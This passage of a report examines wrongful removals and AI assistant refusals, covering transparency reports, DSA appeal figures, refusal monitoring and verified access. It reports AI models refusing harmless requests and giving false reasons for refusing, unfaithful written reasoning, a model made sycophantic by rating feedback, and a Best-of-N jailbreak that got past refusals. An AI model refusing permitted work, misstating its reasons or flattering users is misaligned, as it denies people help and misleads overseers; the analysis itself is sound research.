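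These worries arose from the possibility of surveillance, so a developer that eliminated refusals but kept reviewing conversations might not reduce them. The Wikipedia evidence gives reason to expect that some people avoid asking questions, and the Turkish evidence suggests that this effect could fade if people see no consequences. A few widely reported arrests based on chatbot conversations could strengthen it, even if such arrests were rare.

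### How to measure what users do next

The platform evidence predicts that people will usually respond to an isolated refusal by rephrasing or going elsewhere, and that fear will discourage later speech mainly when they expect someone to act on what they wrote. The evidence on assistants is consistent with this but comes mostly from ratings and interviews. Few studies directly measure what people do after a real refusal.

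A developer could get much better evidence by copying the Facebook study. It would have reviewers pick out the harmless requests among those that scored close to a filter's threshold, then compare users whose requests scored just above the threshold with users whose requests scored just below it. Over the next three months, it would record whether they rephrased the question, returned to the subject, asked about related lawful subjects and kept using the assistant. Browsing history shared by volunteers could show whether people had moved to another service.

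If users asked fewer questions about nearby subjects after a refusal, with no rise elsewhere, that would suggest either that they were afraid or that they thought the rule covered more than it does. To find out which, the developer could randomly show some users an accurate notice about when staff read conversations and when they contact the police, and show others a plain explanation of the content rule. If the notice changed what people asked after a refusal and the explanation of the rule did not, fear would be the more likely cause.

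The study would have to be large. Suppose 10% of users would normally return to a subject within three months. Detecting a fall to 9% would take roughly 14,000 users in each group, at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. Detecting a relative reduction as small as the 3.2% on Twitter would take about 140,000 in each. Large developers have enough users, but outside researchers would need access to the companies' records.

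## What transparency reports reveal and what they miss

Outsiders depend heavily on what companies publish, because only developers have the records needed to test whether refusals discourage people, and most questions about wrongful removal likewise require platforms' internal records. Platforms now publish a lot, partly because governments have forced them to, but very little of it shows how many removals were wrong.

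### Voluntary reports and the Lumen archive

A typical voluntary report gives the number of removal requests a company received and the share it granted. *Facts and Where to Find Them* cites an index of such reports from more than seventy companies. The reports were hard to compare because some companies counted notices while others counted the items listed in them. Most covered only certain kinds of request, often those from governments or copyright owners. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube did not publish reports on how they enforced their own rules until 2018.

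The share of requests that platforms grant does not measure the accuracy of their decisions. Under a 2016 EU code of conduct on hate speech, expert organizations reported posts to the platforms, which complied with 28% of the reports in the first review and 59% in the second. The European Commission called this "important progress", but Keller and Leerssen point out that the figures measure only how often the platforms and the organizations agreed. The rate may have risen simply because the organizations became better at predicting what the platforms would remove.

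The definition of a removal can also make removal rates misleading. Google removed about 54% of the roughly 5 billion links that copyright owners reported to its search engine in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* (2025). Another 35% were not in Google's index, and Google blacklisted them so that they would not appear later. The 54% alone suggests much stricter checking than in 2015, when Google granted 98%, but including the blacklisted links brings the total to about 89%.

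Google's 2018 report on the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to hide results about them, was more useful. It showed that Google had hidden 44.7% of the pages that private individuals asked it to hide, compared with 11.7% for politicians and officials and none for companies. It also described individual decisions, such as hiding a news article about someone's acquittal for domestic violence. Readers could judge these decisions for themselves, although Google had picked the examples.

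The Lumen archive goes further by publishing the complaints themselves. Wendy Seltzer started it at Harvard in 2002 after a conversation with Jonathan Zittrain. Harvard Law School's *Shine On* quotes his concern that takedown requests have an effect even without a court case, and that nobody could track it. By mid-2025 Lumen held about 43 million notices covering almost 10 billion web addresses, according to Bellingcat's *Lumen* (2026).

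In 2016 law professor Eugene Volokh learned of a few removal requests that relied on falsified court documents. He searched the Lumen archive for more, and the research showed that the problem was larger than anyone had understood, according to Harvard Law School's *Shedding light on fraudulent takedown notices*. A report that only counted the court orders Google obeyed would have counted the forgeries as genuine. Volokh could find them because Lumen had kept the documents themselves.

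Lumen works best for checking removals by search engines, which delete a link but leave the page online. To check a social network's removals in the same way, someone would have to keep copies of the deleted posts, some of which are illegal or private.

### Germany's reports and the fine on Facebook

The NetzDG required networks to publish reports twice a year on how many complaints they received for each offense, how quickly they responded, how many people handled complaints and how often they consulted outside lawyers.

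For the second half of 2018, YouTube reported NetzDG complaints about more than 250,000 items, and Facebook reported complaints about 1,048. Facebook's NetzDG complaint form was harder to find, so most users probably reported posts under Facebook's own rules instead. Facebook removed millions of posts under those rules and left them out of its NetzDG report, so its low count is not evidence that it had far less illegal speech.

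In July 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for incomplete reporting. The office said the figures gave a "distorted picture" because it was unclear how many complaints under Facebook's own rules had concerned unlawful posts. By September 2021, the amount in force was the €5 million mentioned earlier.

A complete count would have made Facebook and YouTube easier to compare, but readers still could not have checked whether either company had judged the posts correctly, because the reports did not include the posts.

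### The DSA's database and common template

The DSA extended compulsory reporting to online intermediaries across the EU. They must publish a report at least once a year, and the largest platforms every six months. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that the reports must include error rates for automated moderation. The precision and recall figures discussed earlier come from these disclosures.

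The Commission has also run a public database since September 2023. Whenever a platform restricts a post and sends the author a statement of reasons, it must send an anonymized version to the database. The database and the platforms' reports describe the same decisions, so they should agree.

Trujillo and colleagues collected all 630.27 million records that eight platforms had submitted for the second half of 2025. They compared these with the platforms' first reports under the EU's common template and found some very large differences.

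| Actions, July–December 2025 | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, enforcing its terms on its own initiative (excluding ads) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat, after notices of illegal content | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| X, after notices of illegal content | none | 388,095 |

A researcher who used only the database would miss more than 99% of the actions in the first row. For Snapchat, the database has nearly 600 times as many actions as the report, possibly because Snapchat labeled ordinary user complaints as legal notices in one but not the other. X submitted about 220,000 records without specifying what kind of notice had led to them, so some of the missing actions may be among those records.

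X's records have other problems. In almost all of them, X labelled the removed item "synthetic media", and in nearly all it reported acting without any automation on the day the item was posted, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. They gave X's database records the lowest possible quality score, 1 out of 5, but gave its transparency report 4.67. They suspect that separate teams prepare the records and the report.

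Facebook's and Instagram's totals were much closer, so large platforms can produce roughly consistent figures. The template made the reports easier for a computer to read and compare, which is how the team found so many contradictions, but it did not make the platforms count the same things.

### What a removal count cannot show

Even perfectly consistent records would not show how many decisions were mistakes, because the database describes each decision but doesn't include the removed post or any way to identify it. If two platforms each removed a million posts, and one was wrong 20,000 times and the other 300,000 times, their entries could look the same. If the second platform removed half as many posts the next year, it might have improved its software, relaxed its rules or received less abuse.

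A small sample would be much more informative. If independent reviewers examined 400 randomly chosen removals and judged 40 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Platforms that publish precision figures already do something similar, but their own reviewers decide what counts as a mistake.

Outside reviewers would need the platform to keep the removed posts and give them access. The French government proposed in 2019 that auditors be able to review individual takedown decisions. The DSA allows approved researchers to request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. They could use it to get a sample of removed posts if the platform and its regulator agreed that wrongful removal was a systemic risk.

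### What AI developers publish

Developers publish their own refusal figures mainly in system cards. The developer chooses the test, and outsiders can't repeat it without the prompts. If a developer reports only whether refusals rose or fell, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, outsiders could check the claim by sending the same harmless prompts to the old and new models, as long as both remained available.

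Published rules for model behavior are easier to check. OpenAI's Model Spec allows a model to insult a user who asks for a roast, so anyone can ask for a hundred roasts and count the refusals. Published rules also help expose false explanations for refusals. In the Oversight Board's test, eight of the ten models sometimes refused to write a protest flyer on the ground that they could not target political leaders, then wrote flyers against other leaders. If a developer has published its rules, a user can check whether they include such a ban.

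Developers also publish figures on banned accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for January to June 2026. Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans for the previous six months, and its *Platform Security* (2025) gave 1.1 million for the second half of 2024.

Bans rose nearly eightfold in half a year, but the total doesn't show how much of the rise came from stricter enforcement. Anthropic may also have found violations more easily or had more accounts to ban. Comparisons with 2024 are harder still because the 2026 editions may count more kinds of ban. In the February 2025 edition, the company described bans as a response to violations of its usage policy, while both 2026 editions also mention its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. Anthropic may have changed only the description, however.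 Outsiders can't verify any of these totals, and none of them measures refusals.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for the same six months on government requests for user data (620 for account information, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests) and on reports of child sexual abuse material, but no totals for refusals or bans.

Both companies also publish DSA reports, which would be a natural place for refusal figures. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search feature, custom chatbots called GPTs, a developer forum and the first version of Sora. Its definition of moderation measures includes actions that affect the availability of information, which could arguably cover refusals, but the letter doesn't mention them. It also explains that OpenAI records warnings to users as suspensions of service, so the suspension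 figures overstate how many people lost access.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features of the Claude.ai website that fall under the DSA, and Anthropic notes that the EU template doesn't always suit such a service. The report counts moderation but describes the caution that Claude learns in training separately, as "safety-by-design". A refusal learned in training can therefore stop a user from getting an answer without appearing in the company's moderation figures.

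OpenAI will soon have to disclose more about ChatGPT. In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and OpenAI must meet the stricter duties by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Those duties include independent audits, published risk assessments and access to data for approved researchers. OpenAI estimates in *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* that ChatGPT search had 185.6 million monthly users in the EU, more than four times the threshold of 45 million. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect that the Commission will settle many questions about the designation only as it supervises the company. One of these may be whether OpenAI must report refusals.

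### Monitoring refusals from outside

Outside researchers can measure refusal rates without waiting for developers to publish them, by sending a model their own prompts and counting the refusals. This is much easier than auditing removed posts, because the researchers already have each request and can judge whether it was harmless. They can also repeat the test over time, as their budget allows, or run it on a competitor's model.

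Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built AI Watchman to automatically monitor LLM content moderation over time. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 subjects, most of them from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. Every two weeks, the system asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat the text of each page. The researchers used a fixed version of every page so that Wikipedia edits could not affect the results.

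In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and its successor, GPT-5, refused 1.2%. Dai and colleagues conclude that this confirms OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 refuses less. However, about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates are nearly equal, at about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. GPT-4.1 may have given a false reason in some cases, since it repeated hundreds of pages longer than one it had called too long. But the count also leaves out evasive answers, such as copies with passages removed, which Dai and colleagues found increasingly common in newer models like GPT-5. The study is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 was less restrictive about the pages' subjects.

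The system was better at finding sudden changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse the pages "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", which raised its refusal rate for abortion pages from zero to 20%. These changes look large partly because each group contained only about ten pages.

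To allow for random variation, the researchers ran some pages on GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model always refused "History of abortion" and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had not refused that page before. A page with a steady 75% chance of refusal would give different results in about 38% of consecutive rounds even if the model never changed. But such a page would have less than a 2% chance of being answered three times in a row, so the earlier answers to "Anti-abortion movements" suggest that the model had become more restrictive.

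The cause is much less certain. Texas lawmakers were passing a bill on abortion pills that same week, and Dai and colleagues suggest a possible connection, but their only evidence is the timing. Monitoring can show journalists and researchers when to ask a developer what it changed, but they still need the developer's answer.

Few people ask an assistant to copy out an encyclopedia article, so these refusal rates are weak evidence about everyday use. The monitoring also used the developers' programming interfaces, so to imitate the ChatGPT website, Dai and colleagues combined the models' refusals with flags from a separate OpenAI filter. The filter flagged 2.4% of the pages. More than 80% of those flags were for violence, including one on a biography of Joe Biden that described the car crash in which his first wife and daughter died. The filter and the model made errors on different subjects,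 which only separate tests of each could have shown.

### What the Oversight Board recommends

After finding that models were more reluctant to criticize repressive governments, the Oversight Board recommended that AI companies explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, whether made during training or after release. It said companies should also publish their policy for demands that conflict with human rights law, and investigate whether their models have learned censorship rules by accident. It also recommended giving business customers standard documentation of a model's restrictions, since they may build products on it without knowing what it refuses.

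The Board also wants users to receive a specific notice when a law, a company policy or government pressure has led to a refusal, and to be told which country's law was involved. Meta adopted a similar recommendation from the Board in 2024 and now tells users when it removes a post at a government's request.

For an assistant, this is practical when a filter applies a known rule, because the developer can attach the notice to that rule. It is much harder when the model has learned a vague association between Thailand and trouble, because the developer may not know about the association. If the model wrote the notice, users could get a confident but wrong explanation, as in the Board's tests.

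These recommendations would make government influence easier to see. But a company could follow them all without publishing how often it refuses harmless requests, so it could still refuse far too much for reasons of its own.

### Cost, gaming and help to misusers

Companies have reasons to resist publishing refusal rates. Keller and Leerssen note that platforms found record-keeping burdensome and that critics could use any admission of error against them in court or in the press. An AI developer that published a 5% error rate for medical questions might attract bad press, while a competitor that never measured its error rate would have none to report. This is a good argument for requiring every large developer to publish the same figures.

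The cost depends on the level of detail. Testing 4,000 requests for every combination of ten subjects and ten languages would take 400,000 judgments. At 50 cents each, that is $200,000 for every new version, which a large developer could easily pay but a small one might not be able to. Using real conversations would also require reviewers to read them, which some users already fear. Volunteers could donate conversations, but they may ask different questions from other users.

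Developers could also game the test. If the prompts are public, a company can train its model to answer them and improve its score without making the model more helpful to users. Keeping the prompts secret prevents this but stops others from checking them. An independent tester could use one public set that never changes and one secret set that it replaces regularly. If a model improves only on the public set, the developer has probably trained it for the test.

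The most serious objection to publishing detailed figures is that they could help people who want to cause harm. Knowing that a filter wrongly blocks 8% of harmless biology questions doesn't help anyone make a weapon, but a sudden drop to 0.1% on one narrow subject might show an attacker where the developer had loosened its defenses. Developers could reduce this risk by using broader categories for the most dangerous subjects or by delaying publication. They could also keep recall figures for those subjects private, but then readers could not tell whether a developer had lowered its false positive rate by letting more harmful requests through.

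### A minimal refusal report

A useful report could still be short. The example below describes an invented test of one subject in one language.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test source | Who chose the requests, and who judged them harmless | Random sample of real requests, judged by outside pharmacists |
| Denominator | How many harmless requests the test included | 4,000 |
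| Subject | What the requests were about | Medicines |
| Language | The language of the requests | Spanish |
| Layer responsible | Whether the model or a filter refused | Model 40, filter 20 |
| Version | Which model and filter, and when | Model 3.1 with filter 7, October 2026 |

The false positive rate here is 60 out of 4,000, or 1.5%, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. The developer should list partial answers separately, because otherwise it could lower the rate by replacing refusals with vague replies.

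If the developer left out the source of the test questions, readers would not know whether the 1.5% came from ordinary questions or deliberately tricky ones. Without results for each subject and language, a good average could hide a filter that blocks most biology questions or works badly in Spanish. Reporting the model's refusals separately from the filter's blocks shows which one needs fixing. Outsiders also need to know which version was tested so they can repeat the test or notice an unannounced change.

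The platform evidence predicts that AI developers will mainly publish counts of their own actions. That fits what developers publish now. Anthropic, for example, reports bans every six months but has no regular figure for wrongful refusals. The evidence also predicts that a common template will not be enough to make those counts reliable, but this is untested because developers don't yet report refusals in a common format. The platform studies above also don't show that publishing figures reduced wrongful removals. A refusal report would make errors easier to find, but wrongly refused users would still need a way to get the decision changed.

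## Explanations, appeals and independent review

When a platform removes a post, the author can often ask for an explanation and appeal the decision. In the EU, the author can also take the dispute to an outside body. Few people use these remedies, although those who do often win.

### The copyright counter-notice

A user can contest the removal of their material under the DMCA by sending a counter-notice. The user must give a name and address, accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court, and state under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. The service forwards the counter-notice to the complainant and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant sues.

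Users often contest fewer than 1% of removals, according to evidence reviewed in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022). More than a quarter of the copyright requests in the audits described earlier were open to question, so a shortage of doubtful removals can't explain why users contest so few. Fiala and Husovec suggest that users may decide the post isn't worth the trouble or assume that the complainant knows the law better. Some may also expect the service to ignore them, or fear that it will retaliate by quietly showing their posts to fewer people.

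Sending a counter-notice can also have an expected cost greater than the value of the content. Suppose a user thinks there is a 2% chance that the complainant will sue in response, and a lawsuit would cost $20,000. The expected cost is $400, so the user does better to give up a lawful video worth $300.

### Reasons and complaints under the DSA

The DSA requires less of users. The European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms* explains that the statement of reasons must be clear and specific and tell the content's author how to challenge the decision.

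Explanations may also help users avoid further removals. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert studied 32 million Reddit posts in 2019 and found that users who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. But moderators chose when to explain, and may have explained more often to people who seemed willing to learn.

An author who disagrees with the reasons can complain to the platform for free. According to the European Commission, users appealed 165 million decisions this way in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed almost 50 million (30%) of them.

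Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' figures for the second half of 2025. The platforms reversed their decisions, at least in part, in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not publish the outcomes. A high reversal rate doesn't always mean that the original decisions were careless, since a seller may win by sending a document that the platform had not seen.

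Most decisions still go unchallenged. PwC's *Revolutionizing redress* counts more than 20 billion statements of reasons, which would put the share appealed below 1%, although the two counts may cover different periods. The share is higher on social networks. TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube received about 38 million complaints in the second half of 2025, and Trujillo and colleagues found 630 million decisions by eight platforms in the EU database, which suggests a share of roughly 6%.

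PwC also reports a survey in which about 80% of people who had lost content or an account said they had appealed. The survey and the platform counts can both be right, because people remember the removals they cared about, and a spammer who loses 10,000 posts is unlikely to answer a survey.

Platforms are not allowed to decide these complaints by software alone, as noted in a question in the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026). At 200 complaints per reviewer per day, handling 45.3 million complaints in six months would take about 1,800 reviewers. The DSA therefore lets platforms temporarily stop processing complaints from people who often file baseless ones. YouTube did this 1.5 million times in the same half-year, according to Maynard.

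### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA offers to a "self-graded error rate", but it covers only the decisions people contest.

Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 10,000 of the removals and the platform correctly reverses 3,000. The reversal rate is 30%, but nobody could work out the error rate from these figures. If 50,000 of the removals were wrong, the error rate is 5% and appeals restored 6% of the wrongly removed posts. If 200,000 were wrong, those figures are 20% and 1.5%.

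TikTok reversed 46.2% of complaints in a period when, by its own count, 97.6% of its automated blocks were correct. Both figures can be true because most people whose posts TikTok rightly removed had little reason to complain.

### Review by an outside body

Users can also take a dispute to a certified out-of-court body without first complaining to the platform, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. The largest platforms recorded only 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, or about one for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided.

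Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives some of the most detailed figures. The Centre, based in Dublin, judges whether a platform correctly applied its own rules, with reference to human rights. From April 2025 to March 2026, it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible. It made nearly 3,000 decisions after seeing the disputed material and ruled against the platform in 59% of them.

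| Subject of the dispute | Decisions on reviewed material | Against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Removed posts | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Reported posts left up, all subjects | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Posts reported as hate speech and left up | 1,433 | 70% |
| Suspended accounts | under 150 | 35% |

Both kinds of error were common among these disputes, even under a single rule. The Centre disagreed with platforms in 35 of the 77 cases where they had removed posts as hate speech, and in 1,006 of the 1,433 where they had left up posts reported as hate speech. Stricter platforms would have wrongly left up fewer posts but wrongly removed more.

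The disputes are not a random sample. Three campaign groups that look for hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases about posts left up, and they had good reason to send the clearest ones.

In another 7,378 cases, the platform did not send the material, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. Most of these cases concerned suspended accounts. Including them would raise the share of rulings against platforms from 59% to 88%, but a default ruling shows only that the platform didn't cooperate. Default rulings probably also inflate Maynard's finding that platforms lost 85.5% of out-of-court disputes, compared with 39.1% of internal complaints.

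Thomas Hughes, chief executive of Appeals Centre Europe, reports that platforms often blame "operational limitations" for not sending material, according to Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system*. Some progress has followed, but Google sent two of the more than 850 items the Centre requested between October 2025 and September 2026, according to the Centre's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

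In that later period, which partly overlaps with the first, the Centre received 43,000 disputes and ruled against platforms in 74% of the cases it could review. Scams explain only a little of the rise from 59%. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) puts the number of reviewed cases at nearly 5,000. If about 1,000 of these involved reported scams that platforms had left up, and the Centre ruled against the platform in 86% of them, the rate for the rest was still about 71%. Platforms may have become less accurate, or people may have brought stronger cases.

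### Winning without getting the post back

An outside body can't force a platform to follow its decisions. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports 2025 results for User Rights, a certified body in Berlin that tracks what happens after its decisions. User Rights received 8,749 cases and declared 4,281 inadmissible. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases and in 72.1% of those in which it examined the substance.

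TikTok handled the material as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta. Two of the article's authors work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that its decisions are useful. Still, the gap between companies is too large to dismiss for that reason.

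Appeals Centre Europe has less information about compliance. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that, by August 2025, Meta had implemented about half of the Centre's decisions in the cases where the company responded. Platforms have been much less willing to delete posts they had decided to keep. The Centre made more than 1,000 decisions in disputes from the three campaign groups, and it knew of only a "handful of cases" in which platforms had acted on them.

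Even a successful appeal can come late. A Czech photographer appealed to the Centre in December 2025 after Facebook removed an artistic nude. The picture followed Meta's rules, and Meta restored it in March 2026. The Centre took 65 days on average to decide a case. That delay may be acceptable for a photograph, but if the post announced a protest next week, the decision would come after the protest.

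The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, written by outside researchers, concludes that the system works but depends on platforms cooperating in good faith. This dependence weakens it as a remedy against those same platforms.

### An experiment with fees

Fiala and Husovec tested a stronger version before the DSA existed. They had 148 students at a Dutch university play a game in pairs. One player acted as the platform and had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a way through, which determined whether to "remove" the other player's content. Wrongly leaving content up put the platform's earnings at risk, but wrongly removing it cost the platform almost nothing.

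The platforms learned to remove too much, as the decision rule would predict. They got 42% of decisions wrong, and 72% of those mistakes were wrongful removals. As the game went on, the content owners learned to give up more often, contesting 20% of removals in the first half and 12% in the second.

Some pairs could also use an outside reviewer. The owner paid a 5-token fee to complain, more than the 4 tokens lost through a removal. If the owner won, the platform had to reinstate the content, refund the fee and pay the reviewer. Owners in these pairs contested 44% of removals, and the share of correct final outcomes rose from 58% to 75%.

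Most of the gain came from the reviewer's rulings. The error rate fell from 42% to 36% before any ruling, a drop that could be due to chance, and to 25% after the rulings. The threat of review improved the platforms' first decisions only on easy mazes, so it is unlikely to make a platform much better at judging a difficult parody. The researchers also programmed the reviewer never to make a mistake, so the 25% error rate is optimistic for real disputes.

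The DSA kept independent review but dropped much of the incentive. Rulings don't bind platforms, users pay nothing, and platforms pay for each case whether they win or lose. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) explains that competition between dispute bodies eliminated user fees, because a body that charges will lose users to one that doesn't. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never charged it, and Hungary's body dropped its fee of about €10 in March 2026.

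Sullivan and colleagues argue that per-case fees reward certified bodies for taking more cases rather than better ones. They are not neutral, because they work with an industry group whose member platforms pay those fees. But the certified bodies have a financial interest too. Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board and is now funded by fees per case, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*.

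Either way, the fees are too rare to change how a platform treats most posts. If each dispute costs a platform €100 and there is about one dispute for every 42,000 decisions, the fees add a quarter of a cent to the average cost of a decision, which barely changes B in the earlier formula.

### Asking again

When an assistant refuses to answer a question, the user can rephrase it in ten seconds, perhaps with more detail, so few people would wait 65 days for a ruling.

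Repeating a request works only if the refusal is partly random. When Dai and colleagues tested pages repeatedly, GPT-4.1 refused one page 75% of the time, so a user who tried three times would have had about a 58% chance of at least one answer. It refused another page every time, so repeating that request would not have helped.

Retrying also helps people who intend harm. Hughes, Price, Lynch and colleagues showed in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) that sending up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a harmful request got past GPT-4o's refusals for 89% of the requests tested. A developer therefore can't treat persistence as a sign of innocence. On the most dangerous subjects, the developer may treat persistence as a sign of harmful intent, so an honest biologist who keeps rephrasing a blocked question could receive a warning.

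### When the stated reason is wrong

A user needs to know why an assistant refused a request in order to rephrase it well. A platform can look up which rule a moderator or classifier applied, but a model's explanation of a refusal is generated text and may have little to do with the cause.

In 2025, Anthropic inserted hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. The experiment didn't test refusals, and newer models may do better, but the result is a reason to doubt that asking a model why it refused will reveal the cause.

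False reasons for a refusal lead users to the wrong remedy. A user who believed GPT-4.1's doubtful explanations about length might waste time cutting the text. An invented general ban, like the one in the Oversight Board's tests, could do more damage, because a user who believed it would have no reason to try again.

Users can check some explanations for refusals by changing one thing about the request and sending it again. If the stated reason is length, they can send an equally long text about gardening. If the model accepts it, length was probably not the reason. Developers could run the same kind of check on thousands of refusals and stop their models from giving reasons that fail it. Until then, "I can't help with this, and I'm not sure why" would often be more useful than a confident explanation that may be wrong.

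### Correcting a model for everyone

A platform that grants an appeal usually restores one post, but a developer that corrects a model or filter can fix the same mistake for everyone. Suppose users ask a harmless question about medicines 10,000 times a month, an assistant always refuses it, and one user in 1,000 complains. Those ten complaints would be enough for the developer to find the problem and restore 10,000 answers a month, while ten successful appeals on a platform might restore ten posts.

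Low complaint rates therefore matter less for assistants, as long as someone reads the complaints. Users most often complain with the thumbs-down button beside an answer. It takes one click and carries none of the legal risk of a counter-notice, but the user normally gets no decision and may never learn whether anything changed.

A thumbs-down is also poor evidence that a refusal was wrong, since people with harmful requests dislike refusals too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, and it later said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. A model that learned from every thumbs-down on a refusal could similarly become too permissive.

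A safer approach is to use complaints to find possible mistakes and have people decide which ones are real. For example, pharmacists could review a random sample of medicine-related refusals that users disliked. The developer could then publish how many were wrong and how long it took to correct them. Correction time depends partly on where the mistake lies, because changing a filter is usually easier than retraining a model. But even a simple filter can stay wrong for a long time, as the one that blocked names in ChatGPT did.

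### Banned accounts and age checks

Retrying doesn't help someone who has lost an account, so bans are the closest equivalent to a platform's removals. Anthropic's figures for January to June 2026, given earlier, imply that people appealed 3.5% of its 11.4 million bans. Anthropic reversed 10.6% of the appealed bans, or 0.37% of all bans.

*离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, concludes that appeals are almost useless and that Anthropic would rather ban many innocent users than miss one guilty one. The figures can't support that conclusion, because a 10.6% success rate for appeals could be generous if most banned accounts belonged to spammers or resellers, or far too low if Anthropic's reviewers merely confirmed its software's decisions. An outside review of a few hundred rejected appeals would help to settle the matter.

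Identity checks can cause bans as well as resolve them. In October 2026, users complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had blocked their accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, but a Russian passport doesn't show where its holder lives. The evidence comes from users' own reports, so it can't establish how many bans were mistaken.

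Age checks have a more direct remedy. An adult whom ChatGPT wrongly classifies as a teenager can prove their age by having an outside company check a selfie or identity document. This should correct most errors for people willing to use it. If 30 of the 45 adults wrongly restricted in the earlier example proved their age, the other 15 would still have the teenagers' version of the assistant.

Some of those 15 would have a good reason to refuse. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed identity photos from about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about age. A person who wants to ask a chatbot about abortion or depression may reasonably prefer the restricted version to that risk.

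### Verified access for professionals

Developers can also prevent wrongful refusals by checking who a user is beforehand. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, when it began the rerouting described earlier. Security professionals can verify their identity to regain access to the newer coding model, and companies can apply on behalf of whole teams. OpenAI had announced a similar program for selected life scientists in August 2025. A month later, Anthropic told customers in biology and security that they could ask their account teams to exempt them from some filters.

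Like an age check, verification separates groups with different values of p. In the earlier example, 1,000 people ask the same question, five of them intend harm, and the developer refuses everyone once p exceeds 0.33%. If 600 people verify themselves and only one of them intends harm, p for that group is about 0.17%, so the developer can answer all 600. Among the other 400, p rises to 1%, and the developer still refuses 396 harmless people.

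Those 396 are likely to include students, hobbyists and researchers without a well-known employer. Anthropic's exemption was hardest to reach for individual subscribers, who usually have no account team to ask. They may be worse off than before, since a developer that has satisfied its most vocal professional customers has less reason to improve the filter for everyone else. Publishing the number of applications, rejections and successful appeals by type of applicant would show who is left out.

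Platform evidence predicts that few people will use formal appeals against AI companies, that many of their appeals will succeed, and that outside review will achieve little if the company can withhold the evidence or ignore the result. Anthropic's ban figures fit the first prediction. Its 10.6% reversal rate counts against the second because it is well below the 30% for platforms under the DSA, although the two rates cover different kinds of decision. The third prediction is untested for refusals, but an outside reviewer would have one advantage over Appeals Centre Europe, since users can usually supply the refused request themselves.

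## Legal duties not to restrict too much

An appeal can reverse a wrongful removal, but the removal usually has few consequences for the platform. Some laws address wrongful removals more directly by penalizing false complaints, limiting the filtering that governments can demand, or forbidding platforms to remove lawful material. In the earlier formula, a penalty for wrongful removals raises B, while a limit on filtering demands stops L from rising. Platforms have faced all of these rules, with mixed results.

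### Penalties for false copyright notices

Section 512(f) of the DMCA lets people recover damages and lawyers' fees from anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes copyright. In an early case in 2004, a federal court in California ruled against Diebold, a voting machine maker that had sent notices to suppress internal emails about flaws in its products. Diebold paid $125,000.

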